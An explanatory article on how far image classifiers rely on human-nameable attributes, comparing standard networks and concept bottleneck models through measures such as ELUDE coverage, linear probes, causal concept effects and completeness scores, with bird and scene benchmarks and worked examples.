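# How far image classifiers rely on human-nameable attributes: standard networks and concept bottleneck models compared

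## What does it mean for an image classifier to rely on semantic attributes?

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or kinds of room. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Engineers supply thousands of labeled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the network's numerical weights until most of its answers are right, without anyone writing rules for telling a cuckoo from a tern. Even if the trained network works well, its users may not know what in a picture determined its answer.

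Semantic attributes are properties that people can name and label in an image, such as a bird's curved beak or red wing, or the bed in a bedroom. Much of the literature calls them "concepts". People can usually point to such attributes to explain how they identified a bird or a room. Ordinary training does not require a network to use them, so the network may identify the right species from a texture, a posture or a patch of background that no one has labelled.

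Researchers either look for attributes in an ordinary trained network or build a network that has to predict the attributes before it predicts the class. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the same test to a network of each kind and found that attribute labels reproduced 29.4% of the attribute-based model's predictions and 26.6% of the ordinary model's. How to interpret that gap depends on the meaning of "rely", and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

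### Features and the final layer

A standard network is a classifier that learns to go from pixels to class labels without ever receiving attribute labels. Those in this literature are mostly convolutional: each layer slides small filters across the output of the layer below and records where each filter responds. In their history of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recall that visualisations from 2014 found edge detectors in the early layers of one such network and responses to increasingly complex patterns further up. Near the end, a pooling step averages each filter's response over the whole picture. That leaves a single list of numbers, the feature vector $f(x)$ of the image $x$. A linear layer then gives every class $y$ a score,

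$$s_y(x) = w_y^\top f(x) + b_y,$$

where $w_y$ is a list of weights and $b_y$ a constant, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

Researchers usually study the feature vector just before this last step, $f(x)$. Ramaswamy and colleagues took it from a ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers. According to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), the purpose of a deep classifier is to prepare a representation that a linear classifier can easily use. The vector $f(x)$ is a good choice because everything the network uses from the picture must pass through it, and the step from there to the class is a one-line formula.

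A classifier's features can contain an attribute without the classifier using it. Suppose that some direction $v$ in feature space tracks the colour of a bird's wing perfectly, but $v$ is perpendicular to every weight vector $w_y$. Moving $f(x)$ along $v$ then changes no class score.

### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a composition of two functions. The attribute predictor $g$ takes the image to $k$ attribute scores, one per attribute, and the class predictor $h$ takes those scores to a class:

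$$\hat{y} = h(g(x)).$$

An attribute score may be a probability between 0 and 1 or the unbounded number, called a logit, from which the model computes that probability. The class predictor's only input is these scores. Attribute-based classifiers for faces and animals existed by 2009, but networks trained straight from pixels to classes soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design by resizing one layer of an ordinary network to $k$ units and adding a training penalty that ties each unit to one attribute. People have to supply attribute labels only for training. The survey by Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), *What's in the Bottle?*, covers more than 100 papers on such models, most of which still use a linear class predictor.

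Knab and colleagues also state that the design assumes the true class is independent of the image once the attributes are known. For birds, a complete list of attributes would then identify the species as well as the photograph does. The architecture cannot guarantee this. If the list omits something that distinguishes two species, the model either loses that information or encodes it in the attribute scores in an unintended way.

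Each training image $x_i$ needs a class label $y_i$ and attribute labels $c_i = (c_{i1}, \dots, c_{ik})$. Let $L_C$ measure the error on one attribute and $L_Y$ the error on the class. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to combine these two errors.

Independent training fits the two parts separately, the class predictor on the true attribute labels:

$$\hat{g} = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}), \qquad \hat{h} = \arg\min_h \sum_i L_Y(h(c_i), y_i).$$

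In use, $\hat{h}$ receives predicted scores, which it never met in training. Sequential training removes this mismatch. It learns $\hat{g}$ in the same way, freezes it, and then fits the class predictor to its actual output:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_h \sum_i L_Y(h(\hat{g}(x_i)), y_i).$$

Joint training fits both parts at once:

$$\hat{g}, \hat{h} = \arg\min_{g,h} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y(h(g(x_i)), y_i) + \lambda \sum_j L_C(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}) \Big].$$

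Here the class error also shapes the attribute predictor. If moving the score for "red wing" away from its label helps to separate two species, training will move it as long as the reduction in class error outweighs the increase in attribute error, weighted by $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the attribute error dominates and the scheme approaches sequential training. At $\lambda = 0$, the attribute labels drop out of the formula. The layer still has $k$ units, but nothing connects any of them to a red wing, and the model is a standard network.

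The error rates that Koh and colleagues measured on bird species follow this order. The independent and sequential models erred on 24.0% and 24.3% of test images, the joint model with $\lambda = 0.01$ on 19.9%, and the standard network on 17.5%. A standard network without the narrow layer erred on 17.3%, so nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from holding the units to their attributes rather than from the narrow layer. The term "concept bottleneck model" therefore covers a range of models, and one trained jointly with a very small $\lambda$ can be close to a standard network, even if its units are named after attributes.

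### Birds, rooms and two kinds of label

The main benchmark is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, annotated with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models* (2023) gives the official split as 5,994 training images and 5,794 test images. Each image has annotations from one crowdworker, who was not a birding expert and who also rated their certainty about each attribute from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definitely).

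These original annotations are per-image labels, which record what somebody saw in one photograph. Koh and colleagues thought them too noisy for training, since one worker might call a belly red and another rufous. They therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label, even if the wings are out of sight. These class-level labels are identical for all images of a species. Koh and colleagues then kept only the attributes present in at least 10 species, which cut the list from 312 to 112, and most later work uses this shorter list. The vote erases real variation between males and females and between young and adult birds. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the per-image and class-level labels agree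 on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs.

For rooms and landscapes, the usual network is one trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene classes, from bedroom to science museum. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined such a network using a different collection, ADE20K, whose labels mark objects and parts of objects. ADE20K is their probe dataset, a set of labelled images that researchers use to examine a network after training. They randomly divided 19,733 images into 60% for fitting their explanation, 20% for tuning it and 20% for testing it, and kept the objects and parts that occur in at least 150 of the fitting images. That left 112 attributes, coincidentally the same as the number of bird attributes. Each image has its own labels, so two bedrooms can differ in whether they contain a sink.

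### Decodability, coverage and causal effect

One thing people mean by reliance is that the attribute can be read off the network's features. The standard tool is a linear probe. The researcher freezes the network and trains a small model,

$$p_j(x) = \sigma(v_j^\top f(x) + a_j),$$

to predict the label of attribute $j$ from the feature vector, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe does well on new images, the attribute is decodable. This is a statement about what the features contain. Koh and colleagues call accurate probes a necessary condition for explaining a finished network through attributes, and deny that they are a sufficient one: a probe may show that features carry the width of a joint in an x-ray, but it is hard to test from there whether the width affects the diagnosis. A failed probe is weak evidence in the other direction too. As *A Survey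 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out, the information may be present in a form that a linear model cannot recover.

Coverage is the share of a network's predictions that a simple model can reproduce from human-written attribute labels alone. The researcher trains the simple model to predict the network's output, including its mistakes. For example, if a photograph is labelled as containing sky and trees but no ceiling, the simple model might predict that the network will classify it as an outdoor scene. The 29.4% and 26.6% in *ELUDE* are coverage figures. The calculation doesn't use the network's features, so high coverage shows that the labels are sufficient to predict the network's behaviour on a certain set of images, but not how the network arrives at its predictions.

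The most demanding sense is causal: the prediction changes when the attribute changes and everything else stays as it was. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the effect of an attribute $C$ on a classifier's output $F$ as

$$\mathbb{E}[F(I) \mid do(C=1)] - \mathbb{E}[F(I) \mid do(C=0)],$$

the average output over images $I$ in which somebody has put the attribute in, minus the average over images in which somebody has taken it out. The symbol $do$ marks the difference between editing a picture and merely selecting pictures that already have the attribute. Their illustration is a street scene. Cars and bicycles often appear together, so "car" predicts the answer "bicycle" well, yet erasing the cars may leave a good bicycle classifier's output where it was.

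They also built a case in which they could compute the effect exactly. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, in a dataset where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network ignored colour. Flipping a bar's colour did not change the answer, so the causal effect of colour was zero. Yet TCAV, an established method that scores attributes using directions in a network's features, gave colour a score of 1.0. Photographs are much harder to edit than coloured bars. Some attributes exclude one another, so nobody can change one and hold the rest fixed, and for natural images Goyal and colleagues had to approximate the edits with a generative model. This difficulty largely explains why decodability and coverage are so much easier to measure.

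### A classifier that never looks at the bird

An invented example shows how much these senses can differ. A dataset contains 100 photographs of woodpeckers, all with red crowns, and 100 of terns, none with a red crown. The background is forest in 95 of the woodpecker photographs and water in the other 5, while it is water in 95 of the tern photographs and forest in the other 5. The classifier blanks out the bird, computes a single feature, the share of the remaining pixels that are green, and answers "woodpecker" if that share exceeds one half.

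A probe that predicts "red crown" from this one feature is right for 190 of the 200 pictures, so the attribute is decodable with 95% accuracy. A simple model that receives only the label "red crown", and predicts "woodpecker" whenever it is present, agrees with the classifier on the same 190 pictures, so coverage is also 95%. But repainting every crown changes none of the classifier's 200 answers, because it blanks out the bird and its feature keeps the same value. The red crown therefore has zero causal effect. Both 95% figures are correct, but they arise only because these birds tend to appear in their own habitats. Shuffling the backgrounds at random lowers both to about 50%, the same as guessing.

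Turning this classifier into a CBM does not make it rely on the crown. Suppose it computes a score for "red crown" from the green pixels and predicts the species from that score, which is right 95% of the time. Overwriting a high score with a low one switches the answer from woodpecker to tern, so the score has a causal effect on the class, but the crown in the photograph still has none. Koh and colleagues state that their interventions change the predicted value inside the model, not the attribute in the world. The invented CBM lacks grounding, the property that a score depends on the part of the image a person would inspect. Class-level labels make this failure easy to miss because they are the same for every bird of a species. As Saralajew and colleagues observe, a model that recognises the species by any means can then get every attribute right with a lookup table.

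Real networks are less extreme, though background does influence them. On ordinary photographs, background seems to help only a little. In *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification* (2023), training that emphasised habitat raised one standard network's accuracy on CUB by 0.23 percentage points. Koh and colleagues tested a stronger dependence by pasting each species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffling the backgrounds for the test. The standard network misclassified 62.7% of the test images and the joint CBM 48.2%. The bottleneck reduced dependence on background in this artificial setting, but the error rate remained high.

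A high score for "red crown" may mean that the model responded to a red crown, or only that it responded to trees, which often appear in images of woodpeckers. Someone inspecting the model needs to know which. The distinction matters even more to someone correcting the model. If the class predictor has learned to treat the score as evidence of habitat, a person who looks at the crown and enters the true value is changing a number that means something else to the predictor, so the new prediction may not reflect what the person saw.

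## How is the share of a model explained by attributes measured?

ELUDE (Explanation via Labelled and Unlabelled DEcomposition), a method from Ramaswamy and colleagues, splits a classifier's predictions into a part that attribute labels assigned by people can reproduce and a remainder that requires extra information from the network's features. The coverage figure is the size of the first part. Other researchers have measured something similar by decomposing the network's weights, or by checking how much accuracy remains when predictions use only attribute scores. These methods count different things as explained, so their percentages are not interchangeable.

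### From predictions to coverage

The procedure requires a trained classifier and a probe dataset in which each image $x_i$ has yes-or-no labels $A(x_i) \in \{0,1\}^K$ for $K$ attributes. The researcher runs the classifier on every image and records the class it predicts, $\hat{y}_i$. The explanation has to reproduce these predictions, whether or not they are correct. ELUDE does not use the scores the network gives to the other classes, because Ramaswamy and colleagues think a single predicted class is easier for people to follow.

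The next step is to fit a linear classifier that goes from the labels to these predictions:

$$\hat{W}_A = \arg\min_{W_A} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y}_i,\, W_A^\top A(x_i)\big) + \lambda_1 \lVert W_A \rVert_1 .$$

The matrix $W_A$ holds one weight for each pair of attribute and class. To score a class, the model adds the weights of the attributes that are present, plus a constant. The cross-entropy, CE, is small when the class $\hat{y}_i$ gets a much higher score than the others. The second term, an L1 penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. This penalty makes many weights exactly zero, so a person has fewer attributes to read.

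A larger $\lambda_1$ gives a shorter list and fewer matches. Ramaswamy and colleagues plotted the number of matches against the length of the list and chose a point where the slope changed sharply. They used the same setting for both bird models. A coverage figure from ELUDE therefore reflects a compromise between accuracy and brevity, and a weaker penalty might have produced a few more matches.

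Finally, the researcher counts matches on $M$ images that played no part in the fitting:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_y\, (\hat{W}_A^\top A(x_i))_y = \hat{y}_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a miss.

Even an excellent list of attributes may explain less than 100% of a network's predictions, because the explanation is fitted on a limited number of images, often of a different kind from those the network trained on. To estimate the size of this effect, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a second linear model on the same images, from the network's own features $f(x)$ to its predictions. The ceiling is the share of held-out predictions that this model matches, which was 78.0% for a network that sorts scenes into 16 groups.

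The ceiling is low because the researcher's linear model has to recover the network's weights from the probe images. A standard network computes its class scores from $f(x)$ by a linear formula, so a linear model with exactly those weights would match every prediction. The bird experiments left only about 3,476 images for fitting, or roughly 17 per species. Ramaswamy and colleagues call the ceiling an upper bound, but it is an estimate of what a linear model can learn from these images, not a mathematical limit. With so little data, a model with a few well-chosen attributes could in principle beat it.

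### Ten photographs

An invented example shows how these numbers fit together. A network sorts photographs into bedrooms, kitchens and corridors, and each photograph has a label for "bed" and a label for "sink". Fitting on other photographs has produced this attribute model:

$$s_{\text{bedroom}} = 2 \cdot \text{bed}, \qquad s_{\text{kitchen}} = 2 \cdot \text{sink}, \qquad s_{\text{corridor}} = 1 .$$

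It answers "bedroom" if there is a bed and no sink, "kitchen" if there is a sink and no bed, and "corridor" if there is neither. Here are its results on ten new photographs:

| Labels | Photographs | Network's predictions | Attribute model's answer | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed, no sink | 4 | 4 bedroom | bedroom | 4 |
| sink, no bed | 3 | 2 kitchen, 1 bedroom | kitchen | 2 |
| neither | 3 | 2 corridor, 1 bedroom | corridor | 2 |

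The attribute model matches 8 of the network's 10 predictions, so coverage is 80%. The network predicts "bedroom" six times, so always answering "bedroom" would match 60%, which is the guessing baseline. Suppose a linear model on the network's features matches 9 of the 10. The ceiling is then 90%, and coverage is 80/90, or 89%, of the ceiling.

The baseline is needed because if the network had answered "bedroom" for eight of the ten photographs, a model with no labels could also have reached 80% by always guessing "bedroom". The baseline matters most when there are few classes. With two classes it is at least 50%, while with 200 bird species that the network predicts about equally often, it is close to 0.5%. Ramaswamy and colleagues give ceilings for their scene networks but no guessing baselines, so their figure for telling indoor from outdoor scenes is the hardest to judge.

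The 90% ceiling helps to interpret the two misses, because it means that the network's own features recover something the attribute model does not. If the ceiling had been 80%, the features would have done no better than the labels, and the test would give no reason to think that the labels leave anything out.

The ratio of 89% overstates what the labels contribute, because guessing alone reaches 60/90, or 67%, of the ceiling. A fairer measure subtracts the guessing baseline from both numbers, which gives (80 − 60)/(90 − 60), also 67%. By this measure, the labels supply two thirds of the improvement over guessing that the features supply. A ratio also does not show the absolute level. A network with 40% coverage and a 45% ceiling has the same ratio of 89%, but predictions of its answers from the labels would be wrong 60% of the time.

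### Accounting for the remainder

The second half of ELUDE adds information from the network's features until the explanation comes close to the ceiling. The obvious way to do this is to fit the attributes and the features together:

$$\arg\min_{W_A,\, W_f} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y}_i,\, W_A^\top A(x_i) + W_f^\top f(x_i)\big).$$

This problem has a useless solution in which every attribute weight is zero and $W_f$ is a copy of the network's last layer. The explanation then matches every prediction, and multiplying the copied weights by a large number brings the error arbitrarily close to zero. This solution credits none of the predictions to the attributes, no matter how well they could have predicted the same classes.

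Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore solve two problems in sequence. They first find $\hat{W}_A$ from the labels alone, as above. They then hold it fixed and fit

$$\hat{U}, \hat{V} = \arg\min_{U,\, V} \sum_i \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat{y}_i,\, \hat{W}_A^\top A(x_i) + V^\top U f(x_i)\big),$$

where $U$ has only $r$ rows. It condenses the feature vector into $r$ numbers, and $V$ turns those numbers into adjustments to the class scores. The number $r$ is the rank. Without a limit on it, the added term could be as hard to understand as the original network. With $r = 1$ in the example of the ten photographs, the single extra number might be high for the two "bedroom" photographs that have no bed label. A researcher would then look at the photographs with the highest and lowest values and try to guess what the number stands for.

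The order of the two steps favours the attributes. Suppose the network recognises bedrooms by their wallpaper, and most photographs with a bed also show that wallpaper. The first step will attribute the wallpaper's effect to the label "bed" as far as the two overlap, and only the rest will be attributed to the wallpaper. The second step can also make the opposite error and attribute the effect of a bed to the extra features. Ramaswamy and colleagues describe these features as uncorrelated with the attributes, but nothing in the second problem enforces this. The vector $f(x)$ may contain information about beds, which the second step can use, for instance, to make up for a wrong label.

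To choose the rank, they first find $r_{\text{all}}$, the smallest rank at which the features alone can mimic the network. They then count $r_A$, the number of attributes that kept a non-zero weight, and set

$$r \approx r_{\text{all}} - r_A,$$

which they round to a nearby power of two. The idea is that each attribute takes the place of one direction in the features. For the network with 16 scene groups, they report $r_{\text{all}} = 32$ and $r_A = 29$, so the rule gives 3. In practice they needed a rank of 8 to get near the ceiling, perhaps, they suggest, because the 29 attributes do not capture all 16 groups.

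A linear map onto 16 class scores never needs more than 16 directions, so a minimum of 32 must reflect how the training went rather than what the features require. With 16 in place of 32, the rule would give a negative number. It is better to treat the rule as a starting point for a search and to rely on the measured curve of matches against rank.

### Taking apart the weights

ELUDE treats the network as something to imitate. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, instead analysed the weights $w_k$ that a network uses to score class $k$. This requires a direction in feature space for each attribute. They trained 660 classifiers, one for each object or part, to detect the attribute at each position in the network's last feature map, using images in which annotators had outlined the objects. The weights of each classifier, centred and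 scaled to length one, form the attribute vector $q_c$. They then wrote the class weights as a sum of attribute vectors plus a residual $r$, which here is a vector and not a rank:

$$w_k = s_1 q_{c_1} + \dots + s_n q_{c_n} + r, \qquad s_i > 0 .$$

The method adds attributes one at a time, each time choosing the one that leaves the shortest residual while keeping every coefficient positive.

Since the network's class score is linear in the features, the same split applies to a single image with feature vector $a$:

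$$w_k^\top a + b_k = s_1 q_{c_1}^\top a + \dots + s_n q_{c_n}^\top a + r^\top a + b_k .$$

For one photograph that a network classified as a topiary garden, "hedge" contributed 20.99% of the score, "palm" 7.57% and "tail" 6.60%, while the residual made up 45.97%.

Here, "explained" means that part of the class's weights, or of its score, lies along attribute directions. The method doesn't count matching predictions, so a residual of 45.97% doesn't show whether the network would still have answered "topiary garden" without the residual. The attribute directions come from the network's own features, so if hedges usually appear next to lawns in the annotated images, the "hedge" direction may partly respond to lawns, and the method will count that part as explained by hedges.

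Zhou and colleagues required positive coefficients because they consider the absence of an attribute harder to understand than its presence. This requirement can enlarge the residual. Suppose that the vectors for "bed" and "sky" are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and that the weights for "bedroom" are $(4, -3)$, so a bed raises the score and sky lowers it. Four times "bed" minus three times "sky" describes these weights exactly. With only positive coefficients, the best description is four times "bed", which leaves a residual of $(0, -3)$. The residual's length is 3, or 60% of the whole vector's length of 5, even though both attributes have names. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) later compared such methods in *UFO* and found that the attributes this method selected generally did not overlap with those from a similar method that allows negative weights. They put the difference down to the requirement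 for positive coefficients.

For ResNet50, a larger scene network, the residual averaged 65.9% over the classes. *ELUDE* quotes this number as the share explained, but Zhou and colleagues report it as the residual and conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside their 660 attributes. If the figure is a ratio of lengths, the explained share is not the remaining 34.1%. In the bedroom example, the residual has 60% of the length of the weight vector and the named part has 80%, because the two are perpendicular and their squared lengths add up to that of the whole vector. Zhou and colleagues add that the residual might never reach zero, even with a vast dictionary, because a network may depend on visual features that match no natural human concept.

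### How much accuracy survives

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, asked how well a network could still classify if it kept only its concept scores. They split the network $f$ into a first part that computes features and a second part $h$ that turns features into class probabilities. Each concept is a direction in feature space, and the concept scores $v(x)$ record how strongly the features of each patch of the image point in each direction, with low values set to zero. A function $g$ then tries to rebuild the features from these scores, and the unchanged $h$ classifies the result. The completeness score is

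$$\eta = \frac{\sup_g P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} h_{y'}(g(v(x)))\big] - a_r}{P\big[y = \arg\max_{y'} f_{y'}(x)\big] - a_r},$$

where $y$ is the true class, $a_r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, and $\sup_g$ stands for the best possible $g$. In practice, Yeh and colleagues trained a small neural network with 500 hidden units for this role. If the full network is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 50% of the time, and the concept scores allow 80%, then $\eta$ is 30/40, or 0.75.

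The formula places accuracy on a scale from random guessing to the network's own accuracy. It measures how much of the network's accuracy remains when predictions are based on concept scores, which can differ a lot from coverage. Suppose a two-class network is right on images 1 to 8 out of ten, and the best model based on concept scores is right on images 1 to 6, 9 and 10. Both have 80% accuracy, so $\eta$ is 1 and the concepts count as complete. Yet the two models agree on only six images, so the corresponding coverage would be 60%.

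For the simplest case, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the accuracy term can be worked out without training $g$ at all. Take one concept $c$ and a predictor $h$ that each have the values $+1$ and $-1$, and ask how well the concept predicts the predictor's output:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\mathbb{E}[h(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\big| \, P(c(x) = \ell).$$

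In the example of the ten photographs, let the concept be "bed" and let the predictor be 1 when the network outputs "bedroom" and $-1$ otherwise. The network outputs "bedroom" for all four photographs with a bed label, so the average is 1. For the six without one, it outputs "bedroom" twice and something else four times, so the average is $-1/3$. So $S = 1/2 + 1/2\,(1 \times 0.4 + 1/3 \times 0.6) = 0.8$. This is the accuracy of guessing the network's more common output for each value of the label. The guess is right for 4 + 4 of the 10 photographs, which is the most any function of the label can achieve.

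Adding a single concept can also make a useless set complete. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that checks whether the number of attributes present is odd, where each of the $m$ attributes is present half the time, independently of the others. All $m$ attributes together predict every answer, but if one is missing, the rest predict no better than guessing, and $\eta$ is 0. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the network ignores the listed attributes.

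High scores can be misleading too. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions in frozen networks with random ones and trained a new classifier on the resulting values. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and meaningful concepts did only slightly better than the same number of random directions.

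They explain this with some linear algebra. Suppose the features vary along only $m$ directions, so that $a = Uz$ for some list $z$ of $m$ numbers. Let $P$ be a random matrix that turns the features into $K \geq m$ scores, $c = Pa = PUz$. A classifier can then recover the features as

$$a = U (PU)^{\dagger} c,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, the standard tool for solving such a system, and carry on exactly as the original network did. The function $g$ in the completeness score has much the same freedom, except that it never sees the low values that Yeh and colleagues set to zero. With enough concepts, a high $\eta$ may therefore show only that the scores preserve most of the features, whatever the concepts mean. ELUDE is less vulnerable to this problem because its inputs are zeros and ones from people who never saw the network's features.

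### Reading a match and a miss

A match between the attribute model and the network is evidence only of a correlation on the probe images, as with the invented woodpecker classifier. Matches may also be concentrated among the easy cases. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted linear models to imitate networks that predict a number instead of a class. Some followed their network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simple models. Several even predicted the real data less well than a linear model trained on that data directly. If the same happens with classifiers, an explanation with 80% coverage could miss the images on which the network is better than a simpler model.

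A miss is harder to interpret because it lowers coverage by the same amount whatever caused it. The network classified one of the ten photographs as a bedroom, although its labels included a sink and no bed. The annotator may have overlooked a bed, or the network may have responded to a pillow, which has a name but is not on the list of labels, or to something that has no name.

The labels may contain everything the network uses, but in a combination that a linear model cannot express. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) describes a task in which the answer is "yes" if exactly one of two attributes is present. The two labels determine the answer completely, but a linear model can get at most three of the four combinations right. Debot and Marra point out that extra units can let such a model solve the task by encoding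 "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". The low-rank term in ELUDE could do the same. A researcher would then see a remainder that the labels do not explain and might conclude that the network uses unlabelled information, when the linear model only lacks a third label for "both present".

Some models allow a more direct test. Debot and Marra study networks that predict the class from attribute scores together with a side channel, a set of additional values without names. They replace the side channel's content with values that do not depend on the image and count how many predictions stay the same. If $y_x$ is the normal prediction and $\bar{y}_x$ the prediction after the replacement, their Sidechannel Independence Score is

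$$\mathrm{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[y_x = \bar{y}_x]\big].$$

Like coverage, this measure is the share of predictions that match, but both predictions come from the same model, so it doesn't require a fitted imitation of the network. The same test can't be run on a standard network because it has no separate side channel to replace.

Debot and Marra also use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error of their score, and the same bound applies to coverage. For a share measured on $M$ independent images, the probability of being off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2M\epsilon^2}$. Ramaswamy and colleagues set aside a fifth of their bird images, about 1,159, for the final count. With that many images, the measured coverage of a fixed explanation is within 4 percentage points of its true value with at least 95% probability. The bound is conservative, so the actual error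 is probably smaller, but 4 points is more than the 2.8-point difference between the two bird models.

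## How much of a standard network's behaviour do attributes explain?

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ELUDE most fully on a standard network, a ResNet18 trained on Places365 to recognise 365 scenes, using labelled photographs from ADE20K. To see how the level of detail affects how much the attributes explain, they also grouped the network's answers into 16 broad categories, such as "home or hotel", and into two, indoor and outdoor. Attribute labels reproduced nearly all of the indoor–outdoor answers but fewer than half of the 16-category answers.

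### Indoor and outdoor

For indoor against outdoor, coverage is 95.7% and the ceiling is 97.7%. Only six attributes kept a non-zero weight:

$$s = 2.14\,\text{sky} + 1.44\,\text{tree} + 0.87\,\text{building} - 1.59\,\text{floor} - 1.32\,\text{wall} - 0.61\,\text{ceiling} + b .$$

A positive score means "outdoor". Leaving aside the constant $b$, a street with sky and buildings scores 3.01. A living room with a floor, a wall and a patch of sky in the window scores 2.14 − 1.59 − 1.32 = −0.77, so the model classifies it as indoor despite the sky. With these six labels, a person could predict almost all of the network's outputs at this level.

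### Sixteen categories

With 16 categories, coverage drops to 46.2% and the ceiling to 78.0%, although the model now uses 29 attributes. Coverage varies greatly between categories. For each category, the table shows the share of the images the network placed there that the attribute model also placed there, and the attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative.

| Category | Rate (%) | Attributes with the largest weights |
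|---|---|---|
| Homes and hotels | 99.0 | bed, sky, sink, person, tree |
| Commercial buildings and towns | 93.5 | building, skyscraper, wall, floor, sidewalk |
| Water, ice and snow | 60.6 | wall, building, floor, mountain, road |
| Forest, field and jungle | 40.2 | wall, floor, building, tree, road |
| Workplaces | 14.2 | sky, tree, bed, building |
| Shopping and dining | 12.4 | sky, shelf, person, tree, windowpane |
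| Cultural and historical places | 6.5 | floor, building, car, ceiling, grass |
| Cabins, gardens and farms | 4.7 | floor, tree, plant, house, ceiling |
| Transport (outdoors) | 3.2 | floor, wall, car, road, building |
| Seven other categories | 0.0 | mostly sky, tree, floor and wall |

The 99.0% for homes and hotels is less impressive than it looks, because an attribute model that answered "home or hotel" for every indoor photograph would reach 100% in that row and 0% for every other kind of indoor scene. The actual results are close to this pattern, with low rates for workplaces and shops and zero for indoor transport, sports and cultural venues.

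Overall coverage also depends on which photographs the dataset contains. It is the average of these rates, weighted by how often the network predicts each category, and ADE20K has many pictures of homes. If the network had predicted all 16 categories equally often, the same rates would give a coverage of only about 21%.

### Why coverage falls

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that attributes explain less of a model's behaviour as the model becomes more complex. They used the same network throughout, so "more complex" here means having more possible answers.

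Coverage falls partly because finer categories leave more room for disagreement. If the network predicts "workplace" and the attribute model predicts "home", they disagree about the category but still agree on "indoor". Predictions that match on the finer categories always match on the merged ones, so any imperfect explanation of any network loses coverage as the categories become finer, and the ceiling falls for the same reason. The gap between coverage and ceiling is more informative, and it grows from 2.0 to 31.8 points.

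Rare categories account for some of this gap. The software that Ramaswamy and colleagues used fits a separate model for each category by minimising

$$\lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_i \log\!\big(1 + e^{-t_i (w^\top A(x_i) + b)}\big),$$

where $t_i$ is 1 if the network put image $i$ in the category and −1 if it did not. A small $C$ means a strong penalty on the weights, and for the 16 categories they set $C = 0.01$. At the minimum, every attribute $j$ with a positive weight must satisfy

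$$\sum_{i:\,A_j(x_i) = 1} (y_i - p_i) = \frac{1}{C} = 100 .$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for images in the category and 0 for the rest, and $p_i$ is the probability that the attribute model gives to the category. Because $p_i$ is never negative, the sum can reach 100 only if more than 100 of the images used for fitting both show the attribute and belong to the category. An attribute can therefore be a perfect sign of a rare category and still get no positive weight.

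This fits what the model learned. For five of the seven categories at zero, it uses only one or two very common attributes. Outdoor man-made structures, fields and parks, and industrial sites all have the same two, floor and wall, which probably count as evidence against those categories. The share of reproduced predictions rises once ELUDE adds information from the network's features, but the comparison is unfair to the labels because the penalty applies only to them.

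A weaker penalty alone would probably not close the gap, since Ramaswamy and colleagues chose a penalty at which allowing more attributes added relatively little to total coverage. However, that total mostly reflects the frequent categories, so a weaker penalty could still help the rare ones. Reporting the rates for each category under several penalties would show whether it does.

Missing labels are the other likely cause, because the list of 112 attributes leaves out anything found only in a few unusual places. For the full set of 365 scenes, Ramaswamy and colleagues used Zhou and colleagues' list of 660 attributes and a weaker penalty, $C = 0.1$. Because the attributes and the penalty changed along with the number of answers, comparing the two experiments cannot isolate the effect of complexity.

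Of the 365 scenes, the network predicted 121 more than 25 times each on ADE20K. Even with 660 attributes, the attribute model never matched the network's prediction for 46 of those 121, including arcades, berths and hotel exteriors. It matched more than 80% of the predictions for only eight scenes: bedroom, kitchen, bathroom, dining room, home office, street, highway and skyscraper. "Bed" nearly defines a bedroom and "skyscraper" is itself an attribute, whereas there may be no attribute that identifies an arcade as clearly.

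### What the added directions contain

ELUDE's second step adds a few directions from the network's features to the attribute labels. With 16 categories, four directions raise the share of reproduced predictions above 70%, and eight raise it above 75%, close to the ceiling of 78.0%. With the 365 scenes, 32 directions raise the share to just over 65%, and 64 to just over 70%.

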